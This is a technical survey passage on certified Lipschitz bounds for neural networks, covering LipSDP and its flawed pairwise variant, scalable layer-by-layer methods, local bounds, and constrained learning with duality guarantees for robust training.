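‖W_ℓw_ℓ‖² − L²‖δ‖² + 2 Σₖ wₖᵀTₖ(Wₖ₋₁wₖ₋₁ − wₖ) ≤ 0

The sum runs from k = 1 to ℓ. One matrix inequality covers all the layers, so the bound accounts for how the stretching in one layer lines up with the stretching in the next. The matrix has a row for every input coordinate and every hidden neuron, so large networks require a lot of computation.

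Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions with different numbers of unknowns. LipSDP-Neuron, the version described so far, has a separate weight for each neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one weight for all the neurons in a layer. LipSDP-Network adds a weight for every pair of neurons, which means about half a million unknowns for 1,000 neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues presented LipSDP-Network as the most accurate of the three.

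The choice between the first two matters when the neurons in a layer have very different scales. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. Kuang and colleagues note that LipSDP-Neuron absorbs such rescaling and LipSDP-Layer does not. Applying it to the first neuron of the example gives f(x) = 0.1·φ(10x + 10b₁) − φ(x + b₂), the same function as before, but two of the bounds increase about fivefold:

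| Bound | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 2 | 10.1 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 1 | 5.05 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 | 1 |

LipSDP-Neuron compensates by lowering λ₁ from 1 to 0.01. LipSDP-Layer has to use the same weight for both neurons.

### Accuracy and running time

The 2019 experiments compared the methods on classifiers of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On networks with five hidden layers and a test accuracy above 97%, LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller upper bounds than two competing methods, CPLip and SeqLip. Fazlyab and colleagues also reported that the true constants were very close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treated as a lower bound on L. This norm can exceed L, as in the example with the silent second neuron, where it is 1,000,000 and L is 0. LipSDP-Neuron can never return less than the norm, because its inequalities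 allow every neuron to have slope 1 everywhere. A bound close to the norm is therefore nearly the best that LipSDP-Neuron could give for those weights, but the true constant may still be smaller.

On a computer with nine processor cores, the calculations took these times in seconds:

| Network | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, 500 neurons | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 1 hidden layer, 3,000 neurons | 734.6 | 473.3 |
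| 100 hidden layers of 100 neurons, split | 135.9 | 40.4 |
| 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons, split | 707.6 | 216.5 |

With a single hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took about 140 times as long on six times as many neurons. For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into five-layer pieces, bounded each piece and multiplied the bounds. This handled 50,000 hidden neurons in about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. The resulting bound is less accurate, because multiplying again assumes that each piece stretches most in the direction that the previous piece stretched most. Later methods, some of them from Penn, reduced the running time.

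Among the group's MNIST networks with one hidden layer and at least 95% accuracy, those trained for robustness, with either PGD or a defense based on linear programming, had lower Lipschitz bounds than those trained in the ordinary way. As the training perturbation grew, both the bound and the test accuracy fell. These results agree with the estimates by Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10. A lower Lipschitz bound improves the certificate only if the score gaps do not shrink as much.

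LipSDP's improvement over the product bound varies widely. For a three-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, Kuang and colleagues reported a product bound of 26.78. ECLipsE, a faster relative of LipSDP, lowered it to 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. For an image with a score gap of 10, that would increase the certified radius from 0.26 to 0.40. But finding the best rescaling of the neurons and then multiplying the norms gave 21.94 in 31 seconds, so more than half of the improvement came from rescaling. For networks trained with an adaptive optimizer, they found that ECLipsE had almost no advantage over this rescaled product bound.

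### The error in the tightest variant

LipSDP-Network relied on an additional inequality for every pair of neurons i and j:

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · [(vᵢ − vⱼ) − (wᵢ − wⱼ)] ≥ 0

The off-diagonal entries of T came from weights λᵢⱼ ≥ 0, one for each pair. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that the inequality is false.

The two-neuron example shows why. Both neurons' inputs change by δ, so v₁ − v₂ = 0 and the left side equals −(w₁ − w₂)². The inequality could hold only if both outputs always changed by the same amount. But with b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1, moving x from −1 to 1 raises the first neuron's output from 0 to 2 and leaves the second's at 0, so the left side is −4.

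This false inequality ruins the bound. If the pair has weight 1 and the single-neuron weights are zero, the condition for a valid L becomes

(w₁ − w₂)² − L²δ² − 2(w₁ − w₂)² = −(w₁ − w₂)² − L²δ² ≤ 0

This condition holds for every L, however small, so LipSDP-Network would certify a Lipschitz constant arbitrarily close to 0 for a function that rises from 0 to 2.

Pauli and colleagues' published counterexample is the same function with tanh in place of the ReLU, shifted down by 0.5. It closely follows a cosine between −π/2 and π/2, and its steepest slope is about 0.93, but the program again accepts any positive bound. They also tested the pair inequality directly for two ReLUs, whose inputs change from −1.5 to 0 and from 0 to 1. They report that the quadratic expression equals −2. The correct value is −3, but any negative value refutes the lemma.

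The proof went wrong when it moved from the neurons' values to changes in those values. It began with a true statement about a single network input. If neurons i and j receive uᵢ and uⱼ, then φ(uᵢ) and φ(uⱼ) are two points on the same curve, so φ(uᵢ) − φ(uⱼ) lies between 0 and uᵢ − uⱼ. The proof then replaced φ with the function that converts a change v in a neuron's input into a change in its output:

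φ(z + v) − φ(z)

Here z is the neuron's input before the change. For a fixed z, this function is also slope-restricted. But z differs from neuron to neuron, so the two neurons follow different curves, and the statement about two points on one curve no longer applies. In the example, the first neuron starts at z = 0 and the second at z = −2. Increasing both inputs by 2 raises the first output by 2 and leaves the second unchanged.

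The inequality w(v − w) ≥ 0 still holds because it involves only one neuron and one curve. The proof is therefore correct whenever T is diagonal, which covers LipSDP-Neuron, LipSDP-Layer and their reported results. The values computed by LipSDP-Network are not guaranteed to be upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the LipSDP paper, had called its claims theoretically justified. The group repeated the mistake in later work. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), including Robey, Hassani and Pappas, sped up LipSDP by splitting its large matrix inequality into smaller ones. They allowed couplings between neurons up to τ positions apart and reported bounds that tightened rapidly as τ increased. In a footnote added after publication, they acknowledged the counterexample and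 wrote that in general only τ = 0, the diagonal case, certifies the Lipschitz constant. Their method of splitting the matrix inequality is still valid.

### Couplings that do hold

Relations between neurons can still improve the bound if they hold for every pair of inputs. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, characterized all the quadratic inequalities that hold for changes in a layer of ReLUs. Each ReLU is on or off at each of the two inputs, which makes four cases per neuron and 4ⁿ for n neurons. In each case, the outputs depend linearly on the absolute values of the neurons' inputs, and absolute values are never negative. An inequality is therefore valid exactly when, in all 4ⁿ cases, a certain matrix is copositive, meaning that its quadratic form is at least zero for every vector without negative entries.

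They tested this on a network with three ReLUs, which has 64 cases. The bound with diagonal T was 1.2528. The complete set, with copositivity replaced by a stricter condition that a semidefinite program can handle, lowered it to 1.1817. The largest ratio of output change to input change among 10 million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the new bound is tight to four decimal places. It took 3.6 seconds to compute, compared with 0.3 for the diagonal bound. Ten neurons would involve more than a million cases, so the complete set is practical only for very small networks.

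A cheaper option is to use a few valid inequalities from the complete set. Vahedi Noori and colleagues found one for pairs of neurons:

(v₁ − v₂)² + 2w₁w₂ ≥ 0

If v₁ and v₂ have the same sign, so do w₁ and w₂, and both terms are at least zero. If the signs differ, w₁w₂ is at least v₁v₂, and the left side is at least v₁² + v₂². The argument uses only each neuron's own slope limits, so it holds even when the neurons start from different points. However, adding this inequality to the diagonal ones did not lower the bound in the three-neuron test. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) extends this work to recurrent networks, with constraints that link a neuron's behavior at different times.

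Other activation functions need their own inequalities. MaxMin, common in networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, takes two numbers and returns the larger, then the smaller. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but rewriting it with ReLUs and applying LipSDP gives a bound of √2. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) removes this gap with inequalities based on two properties of sorting: it leaves the sum of the numbers unchanged, and it never increases the distance between two lists.

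The original pair inequality can also be used to compute a local bound. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) bounds how far the output can move when the input stays within ε of a fixed point x₀. Because the output at x₀ is known, its program describes the neurons' values at the perturbed input instead of the changes in those values. Two neurons at the same input lie on the same curve, so the pair inequality holds for them. The program also includes the biases, so the bound can reflect which neurons are active near x₀. If the bound is at most g/√2, no perturbation within ε changes the prediction.

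Ebihara and colleagues used an even larger family of valid inequalities and derived a test that can show when the resulting bound is exact. When the test succeeds, it also yields the worst perturbation. The program is intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first replaced each network with a smaller one that gives identical outputs near x₀.

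## Lipschitz bounds for larger networks, for training and for control

LipSDP becomes too slow for large networks because a standard solver factorizes matrices at least as large as LipSDP's own matrix at every iteration, and the work grows with the cube of their size. The single-layer timings by Fazlyab and colleagues roughly fit this, growing at about the 2.8th power of the number of neurons. Adding layers enlarges the matrix just as adding width does. Most later methods reduce the work by using the fact that each layer feeds only the next one.

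### Splitting the matrix into blocks

Because of this layered structure, most of the matrix's entries are zero, and the rest lie in overlapping blocks along the diagonal. Xue and colleagues used chordal decomposition, a theorem about such patterns, to replace the large matrix inequality with a smaller one for each block.

A matrix with three rows shows why this loses nothing:

[ 1, 1, 0 ; 1, m, 1 ; 0, 1, 1 ]

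It is positive semidefinite exactly when m ≥ 2. Its two overlapping blocks share the middle entry, so splitting m into a + b gives the blocks [ 1, 1 ; 1, a ] and [ b, 1 ; 1, 1 ]. The first is positive semidefinite when a ≥ 1 and the second when b ≥ 1, so a split that satisfies both conditions exists exactly when m ≥ 2. LipSDP requires a negative semidefinite matrix, which only reverses the signs.

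The largest network that Xue and colleagues tested had 50 layers, 50 neurons per layer and two inputs. Its matrix has 2,452 rows, and the decomposition splits it into 49 blocks of at most 100 rows each. On 50 networks with random weights, the bounds were identical to LipSDP's, and the method ran much faster on networks with more than 20 layers. With ten layers or fewer it was not clearly faster, because the solver also has to make the blocks add up to the original matrix. Computing the product of the layer norms, by comparison, took less than 0.1 seconds for every network.

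### One layer at a time

Chordal decomposition still solves for all the layers together. ECLipsE (2024) works through them in order, passing a single matrix from each layer to the next.

Suppose the input changes by δ and the first hidden layer's output by w₁. The neuron inequalities give w₁ᵀΛ₁(W₀δ − w₁) ≥ 0, where Λ₁ is a diagonal matrix of neuron weights. Subtracting twice this quantity from ‖δ‖² can only lower it:

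‖δ‖² ≥ ‖δ‖² − 2w₁ᵀΛ₁(W₀δ − w₁)

The smallest value of the right side over all δ is w₁ᵀM₁w₁, with M₁ = 2Λ₁ − Λ₁W₀W₀ᵀΛ₁. If δ has length at most 1, then w₁ lies in the ellipsoid w₁ᵀM₁w₁ ≤ 1. Repeating the step for each hidden layer k, starting from M₀ = I, gives

Mₖ = 2Λₖ − ΛₖWₖ₋₁Mₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖ₋₁ᵀΛₖ

After the last hidden layer, L² is at most the largest eigenvalue of W_ℓM_ℓ⁻¹W_ℓᵀ.

This recursion would reproduce LipSDP's bound with the best possible Λₖ. ECLipsE chooses each Λₖ by solving a small semidefinite program that involves only Mₖ₋₁ and the weights on either side of the layer. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to depth. However, a choice that suits the next layer may not suit the ones after it, so the final bound can be larger than LipSDP's.

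ECLipsE-Fast avoids semidefinite programs. It gives all the neurons in a layer the same weight, 1/σ, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of Wₖ₋₁Mₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖ₋₁ᵀ. For the two-neuron function φ(x + b₁) − φ(x + b₂), σ = 2 and the bound is √2, about 1.41, compared with 2 from the product of norms and 1 from LipSDP.

Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that any weight c/σ with c between 0 and 2 gives a valid bound, not just 1/σ. In the two-neuron example the bound is √(2/c), so raising c from 1 to 1.9 lowers it from 1.41 to 1.03. They also derived formulas that give each neuron its own weight. One, ECLipsE-GC, replaces the eigenvalue with the sum of absolute values in each row of the same matrix, which is faster to compute.

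On a three-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, the best of the new formulas lowered ECLipsE-Fast's bound from 18.79 to 17.32. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, ECLipsE-GC lowered the bound from 74.57 to 67.64. But on an MNIST network with 400 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-GC gave a looser bound than ECLipsE-Fast, 21.38 compared with 19.92. Syed and Hu found no rule for predicting which formula would be best, so they recommend computing all of them and keeping the smallest result. The largest networks they tested had 100 layers of 160 neurons.

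### Local constants

All these bounds are global, so they hold for any two inputs, however far apart. Certifying one image requires a bound only for inputs close to it.

Suppose a classifier decides by the sign of a single score, which is −1 for x below −0.1, 10x between −0.1 and 0.1, and 1 above 0.1. Its global Lipschitz constant is 10. At x = 3 the score is 1, so the global constant certifies a radius of 1/10. But the score is flat between 1 and 5, so the local constant within distance 2 of x = 3 is zero, and the classifier's decision doesn't change anywhere within that distance. In general, a local constant computed for radius ε can certify no more than ε, so it helps to try several values of ε.

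Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, adapted the layer-by-layer method to compute local bounds. At each layer, the recursion already bounds how fast every neuron's input can change. Multiplying this rate by ε gives the range of values the neuron can receive, which limits its slope. For example, a tanh neuron whose input stays between 1 and 2 has a slope between 0.07 and 0.42, compared with the general limits of 0 and 1. Narrower limits can only lower the final bound. This calculation also uses the biases, which global LipSDP ignores.

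The effect can be very large in deep networks. For a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product of norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the local bound fell towards 0.0015 as the radius shrank. That limit is the size of the gradient at the centre, and no valid local bound can be smaller, so the method is almost exact for small enough regions.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested networks with up to 70 layers of 120 neurons, with a limit of one hour per calculation. With 60 layers of 120 neurons, their most accurate version gave a bound over a billion times smaller than LipSDP-Neuron's. Their bound covered a ball of radius 1 around one point, while LipSDP-Neuron's covered the whole input space and came from multiplying the bounds of ten-layer pieces. These differences may explain much of the gap.

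The gain was smaller on a trained network. For an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers and at least 98% accuracy, the average radius certified using the local bounds was 6.14 times the average certified using the product of norms. The comparison covers 20 sampled points and does not separate the benefit of using local bounds from LipSDP's usual advantage over the product of norms.

### Training under a Lipschitz limit

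A developer can impose a small Lipschitz constant during training by minimizing the loss subject to a certified bound of at most L*. The LipSDP condition is hard to use for this because it contains the product TW₀. The problem is convex when the weights are fixed and only T is unknown, but it becomes nonconvex in training, where T and W₀ are both unknown.

ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, changed variables to make the condition convex again. Their algorithm alternates between gradient steps on the network's weights and a semidefinite program for the certificate, while penalizing any disagreement between the two. The cost of the program still grows with the cube of the number of neurons. For larger networks they proposed a separate inequality for each layer, checked on random low-dimensional subspaces.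 However, the smallest constant that satisfies a layer's inequality is the square of its spectral norm, so combining the layers gives the product bound again. An inequality that holds on a subspace can also fail elsewhere, so a certificate still requires a check of the full matrices.

Kuang and colleagues penalized the product of norms directly. They periodically multiplied the penalty's weight by the ratio of the current bound to the limit, so a bound of 30 with a limit of 20 would raise the weight by half. They combined this with an activation that turns each number x into the pair (cos x, sin x). The pair changes at the same rate as x, so no neuron has a flat region that would make the product bound needlessly large.

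Other networks satisfy the limit by construction. A convex potential layer, for example, computes

h − (2/‖W‖²) · W φ(Wᵀh + b)

where φ is the ReLU. In one dimension its slope is 1 when the ReLU is off and 1 − 2 = −1 when it is on, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 whatever the weights are. A network of such layers can use ordinary training. Another design, called Sandwich, builds its layers so that the whole network satisfies the LipSDP condition.

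A strict limit restricts how confident a classifier can be. Suppose L = 1 and two images at distance 1 have different labels. The gap between the two class scores can change by at most √2 from one image to the other, so the correct class leads by at most 0.71 on at least one of them. With two classes, the correct class then gets a probability of at most 0.67 on that image.

Kuang and colleagues compared six methods on MNIST at ten limits from 10 to 100. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% in every case, so the limits had little effect on accuracy on this dataset. The training loss was more sensitive, and for their own method it rose from 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ at a limit of 100 to 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ at a limit of 10. MNIST is too easy to show how much the same limits would reduce accuracy on photographs.

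Their second task, compressing and reconstructing MNIST images with a limit of 1, was more demanding. With 32 numbers per compressed image, principal component analysis, a classical linear method, had an error of 17.24. Convex potential layers had an error of 17.25 and Sandwich 19.10, so neither improved on the linear method despite being nonlinear. The cosine and sine network had an error of 13.28, which suggests that part of the other two networks' error comes from their architectures and not from the limit itself.

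### Neural networks in feedback control

A neural controller reads the state of a machine and outputs a command, which changes the state it reads next. The controller's Lipschitz constant bounds its gain, the largest factor by which it amplifies a change in the state. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability if the gains around the feedback loop multiply to less than 1.

Suppose a machine's next state is 0.5x + f(x), where x is its current state and f is a controller with Lipschitz constant L. If two copies start in different states, the distance between them is multiplied by at most 0.5 + L at each step, so they are certain to converge if L < 0.5. If the slope of f is always between −1 and 0, the difference between their states is multiplied by a number between −0.5 and 0.5, so they converge even if L = 1. The small-gain test can't show this because it uses only the size of the slope,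 not its sign.

In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) developed a test that keeps some of this information. A method that needs little computation, such as ECLipsE, handles all layers but the last. A semidefinite program then analyses the machine together with the end of the network. The program's size depends on the widths of the last two layers but not on the network's depth. If the test fails, the algorithm adjusts how it weights the network's inputs and tries again. Repeated failure does not show that the system is unstable.

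They applied several methods to a simple simulated machine with an uncertain component and a network with 50 neurons per layer, using a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The table shows the certified limits on how much the system amplifies outside disturbances, with one column per network. Lower limits are better.

| Method | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full semidefinite program | 6.41 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
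| Chordal decomposition | 6.41 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Small gain with ECLipsE | 7.39 | 7.67 | Over an hour |
| Small gain with ECLipsE-GC | 8.11 | 9.47 | 7.61 |
| New test with ECLipsE-GC | 7.03 | 7.88 | 6.92 |

Both exact methods ran out of memory at 80 layers, so chordal decomposition did not let the full program handle deeper networks here.

Wang and colleagues also analysed a simulated spacecraft docking with another. A network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrected the commands of a conventional controller, and the strength of each thruster could vary by 5%. The full semidefinite program certified that the system amplifies thrust disturbances by a factor of at most 1.15. The best small-gain bound was 1.79, and the new test lowered it to 1.23. These certificates guarantee that any two undisturbed trajectories approach each other, but a further assumption is needed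 to guarantee that the spacecraft settles at a fixed point.

### Norm balls and attention

A Lipschitz certificate covers only changes that are small in the chosen norm, but some harmless changes are large. In a 28-by-28 image of alternating black and white columns, with pixel values of 0 and 1, shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1, an ℓ2 distance of 28. A certificate large enough to include this shift would also include every other image of that size, so shifts and rotations need a different kind of guarantee.

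Transformers, the networks behind current language models, present a more basic difficulty, because standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. A self-attention layer replaces each token, a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, with a weighted average of all the tokens. In the standard form, the weights are proportional to the exponential of the dot product between tokens. Suppose each token is a single number and the three tokens are 0, a and −a. The weights for the first token are equal, so its output is 0. If the first token increases slightly, its output increases (1 + 2a²)/3 times as fast. This rate is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, and it has no upper limit. LipSDP's inequalities do not apply to self-attention either, because they describe functions of one number at a time, while attention multiplies tokens together.

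A finite constant does exist if the tokens stay within a fixed size, or if the layer computes its attention weights differently. In 2021 Hyunjik Kim, George Papamakarios and Andriy Mnih proposed basing the attention weights on the distance between tokens, which gives a finite constant under a restriction on the layer's weight matrices. Their bound still grows with the number of tokens. In 2025 Laker Newhouse and colleagues enforced Lipschitz bounds on transformers throughout training, including one with more than 100 million parameters. To match an ordinary transformer's accuracy on internet text, they had to let the bound rise above 10²⁰⁰, which is far too large for a useful certificate.

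## Learning under constraints and what duality guarantees

A Lipschitz limit restricts how a network's output can change. A developer may also want to limit the network's average loss on a particular kind of input, such as clean images. The weight β in TRADES does this only indirectly, since nobody knows in advance what clean loss a given β will produce. Constrained learning lets the developer set the limit directly.

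### A budget for clean loss

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, defined the general problem as minimizing one expected loss while keeping others below chosen levels:

min_θ E₀[ℓ₀(f_θ(x), y)] subject to Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(f_θ(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m

Each expectation can use its own data, so a constraint can apply to one group of people or to attacked images. For robustness, Chamon and Ribeiro minimized the clean loss and put a ceiling on the loss under attack. Robey and colleagues swapped the two. If A(θ) is the adversarial risk and S(θ) the average clean loss, their problem is

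min_θ A(θ) subject to S(θ) ≤ c

where c is the clean-loss budget. The Lagrangian replaces the constraint with a price:

L(θ, ν) = A(θ) + ν(S(θ) − c)

The dual variable ν ≥ 0 is the weight on the clean loss in L. For a fixed ν, minimizing L over θ is ordinary training on a weighted sum of two losses. Let d(ν) be the minimum. Any network that satisfies the constraint has S(θ) − c ≤ 0, so its L is at most its adversarial risk. Therefore d(ν) never exceeds P*, the lowest adversarial risk possible under the constraint. The dual problem is to maximize d(ν) over ν ≥ 0. The maximum is D*, and the duality gap is P* − D*.

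Primal-dual training alternates between lowering L with ν fixed and updating ν:

ν ← max(0, ν + η(S(θ) − c))

The dual variable rises while the network is above the constraint's limit and falls when it is below. The following numbers are invented and assume c = 0.5, a step size η of 1, and training that finds the exact minimum each time.

| Round | ν | Adversarial risk | Clean loss | d(ν) | Next ν |
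|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.300 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.38 | 0.60 | 1.420 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 1.425 | 0.45 |

The third network is within the budget and has an adversarial risk of 1.45. Since d(0.5) = 1.425, no network within the budget can have a risk below 1.425, so the third network's risk is at most 0.025 above the lowest possible.

Training a network to convergence for every value of ν takes too long, so Chamon and Ribeiro updated ν once per pass through the data. They acknowledged that their convergence proof doesn't cover this shortcut. In one CIFAR-10 run by Robey and colleagues, the clean loss started above the budget and ν rose for several passes. Once the constraint held, ν fell and training concentrated on the robust loss.

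### Why rich models have a small duality gap

For nonconvex problems the duality gap can be large. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, discuss minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. For ε = 0.5 the solution is x = π/6, where cos x is 0.866. But the Lagrangian, cos x + ν(sin x − 0.5), is concave in x for every ν ≥ 0, so its minimum is at 0 or π/2. The largest dual value is 0.5, at ν = 1, which leaves a gap of 0.366.

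At ν = 1 both endpoints are minimizers. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an average sine of 0.5, which meets the constraint on average, and an average cosine of 0.5, which equals the dual value. The gap arises because the original problem requires a single point instead of a random mixture.

Classifiers can largely avoid this drawback by averaging their outputs. Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true class. Choosing one at random gives an average cross-entropy of 0.40, while averaging the outputs gives a probability of 0.7 and a cross-entropy of 0.36. Cross-entropy is convex in the output, so averaging the outputs never does worse than choosing at random does on average. The same is true of adversarial risk, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. If a class of functions contains all such averages, the constrained problem over that class is convex.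 It then has no duality gap if some function in the class is strictly below the budget.

A set of networks of fixed size usually doesn't contain all the averages of its members. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore assumed that for any function in the larger class, some network comes within α of it at every input. If the loss changes by at most M per unit change in output, replacing a function with its nearest network changes each average loss by at most Mα. To keep the network within the budget, the proof starts from a function that meets a tighter budget, c − Mα. Tightening the budget raises the optimal risk by at most ν*Mα, where ν* is the dual variable of the tightened problem, so the gap is at most (1 + ν*)Mα.

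The last requirement is uniform convergence, which is needed because the learner has only N examples. With high probability, the average loss over those examples must be close to the expected loss for every network in the class at once.

Chamon and Ribeiro also stated that any class learnable without constraints is learnable with them, by solving the constrained problem on the sample. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) qualified this with a counterexample with two candidate models. The better model, with a loss of 1/16, meets two constraints exactly. Any sampling error that makes one constraint look satisfied makes the other look violated, so solving the sample problem almost surely gives the second model, whose loss is 1/8, even with more data. A dual method is less brittle here because it penalizes a tiny violation instead of rejecting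 the model.

The 2021 paper also extended the theory to nonconvex losses such as the 0-1 error. The argument combines classifiers by using one on some inputs and another on the rest, instead of averaging their outputs. This is harder to apply to adversarial risk, because an attacker can push an image across the boundary between the two sets of inputs.

### The bound for robust training

For the problem with a clean-loss budget, Robey and colleagues' Proposition 4.4 gives two guarantees. Let D̂* be the dual value computed from N examples. With high probability,

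|P* − D̂*| ≤ Mα + (1 + ν̄) · max(ζ_A, ζ_S)

and at least one minimizer of the sample Lagrangian, at the optimal ν, satisfies

S(θ) ≤ c + ζ_S

The term Mα is the error from using networks of limited richness. The uniform convergence errors ζ_A and ζ_S, for the adversarial and clean losses, shrink as N grows. The factor ν̄ is the larger of the optimal dual variables of the sample problem and of the true problem over the averaged class. For example, with the invented values M = 1, α = 0.01, ν̄ = 0.5 and ζ_A = ζ_S = 0.02, the bound is 0.01 + 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.04.

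The first term is too small. It lacks the factor 1 + ν* from Chamon and Ribeiro's bound because the proof compares Lagrangians with budgets c and c − Mα but omits their difference of νMα.

A small example shows that the factor is needed. Suppose there are 21 classifiers, numbered k = 0 to 20, and the loss is 1 minus the probability of the true class, so M = 1. Classifier k has a clean loss of 0.10 + 0.02k and an adversarial loss of 0.90 − 0.02k. Any average of these classifiers is within α = 0.01 of one of them. If the clean loss can be at most c = 0.199, the best classifier is k = 4, with an adversarial loss of 0.82. The dual value is 0.801, at ν = 1. The gap of 0.019 exceeds Mα = 0.01 but is below the corrected bound of 0.02.

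The correction matters most for tight budgets, where the dual variable ν* can be large. Robey and colleagues showed that ν* is at most A(θ′)/c, where θ′ is any network with zero clean loss. At ν*, the minimum of the Lagrangian equals the optimal risk, which can't be negative, so the Lagrangian's value at θ′, A(θ′) − ν*c, can't be negative either. If A(θ′) = 4 and c = 0.5, ν* could be as high as 8, which would multiply Mα by 9.

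### Which minimizer training returns

The guarantee on clean loss covers only one of the minimizers, and training may return another. In the example with 21 classifiers, all of them minimize the Lagrangian at ν = 1, but their clean losses range from 0.10 to 0.50, and most exceed the budget of 0.199. The proposition also assumes exact minimization over all the weights, which nobody can verify for a deep network.

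Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, showed the difficulty on a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They required predictions to change little when a person's recorded gender or race changed. In the later part of training, 85% of the iterations shown violated at least one constraint. The traditional remedy is to save many of the networks from training and pick one at random for each prediction, which is impractical for large models.

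They then proved a bound that applies to every minimizer at the optimal dual variables. If the objective is strongly convex in the function's outputs, the ideal problem over functions has a single minimizer for each set of dual variables, and the minimizer at the optimal dual variables meets the constraints. If the networks are rich enough to approximate all functions in the class, their minimizers must have similar constraint values. The error bound is proportional to √α with everything else fixed, so reducing α by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by a factor of 10. In their experiment, richer models reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of 10, and the last network did about as well as the random choice.

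The theorem needs more assumptions than the earlier ones. All the losses must be smooth, some function must satisfy a stricter version of the constraints, and the constraints' derivatives must be linearly independent at the solution. The theorem also doesn't account for sampling error. Adversarial risk is generally not smooth, because it has kinks where the worst perturbation switches, and not strongly convex, because it doesn't depend on outputs at inputs that no attacker would choose. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover training with a clean-loss budget.

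*AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) changed the Lagrangian instead. It replaced νv with νv + av², where v is the amount by which a constraint is violated, and the new term becomes constant once the constraint holds by a large enough margin. In the cosine example, ν = 0.577 and a = 3 put the minimum exactly at π/6. The paper proved that this augmented Lagrangian removes the fixed approximation error, so enough data can bring the result arbitrarily close to the best network. On the same reoffending data, the dual variables oscillated less, and the last network was slightly more accurate and met the constraints better. But the full guarantee still requires uniform convergence, independent constraint derivatives and a condition on second derivatives at the solution, and networks with ReLUs don't have second derivatives everywhere.

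Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, traced the remaining obstacle to the problem itself. When several functions minimize the Lagrangian, the dual problem determines only an average of their constraint values, as with the coin toss between 0 and π/2. They defined a number that measures how far this average can be from what a single optimal function achieves. This number is zero when the dual function is differentiable. In that case, under further conditions and with enough data, the learner meets the constraints to any desired accuracy. Their results are for kernel methods, whose statistics are much better understood than those of deep networks.

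### A learned price or a fixed one

With exact minimization, a penalty whose weight is fixed at the optimal ν has the same minimizers as the Lagrangian. Learning ν lets the developer choose c, which has a direct meaning, and find the weight through training.

Ramirez and colleagues tested how much tuning this saves. They trained a two-class classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values spread over six orders of magnitude, first as fixed penalty weights and then as step sizes for the dual variable. None of the weights hit the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. At the target, the classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed weight that satisfied the constraint. A finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable one, so the result is mainly about how much searching is needed. Updating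 the dual variable made a training run 5.2% slower in this task and 1.6% slower in another.

Constraints also have drawbacks. Plain alternating updates don't converge on the cosine problem, and damping them adds another setting to tune. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that penalties suit soft preferences with no clear threshold, and that a constraint met on training data may not hold on new data.

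The evidence from robust training is mixed. On CIFAR-10 with a constraint budget c of 0.5, Robey and colleagues' algorithm, DALE, reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 48.4% under a 20-step PGD attack. Fixing the weight ν at 0.1 improved both, to 86.4% and 49.5%. A looser budget of 0.8 gave 85.0% and 50.1%, and no fixed weight from 0.1 to 1 matched that robust accuracy. Robey and colleagues attributed this advantage to updating ν, but the smallest fixed weight had the highest robust accuracy of the fixed weights tested, so a weight below 0.1 might have matched DALE.

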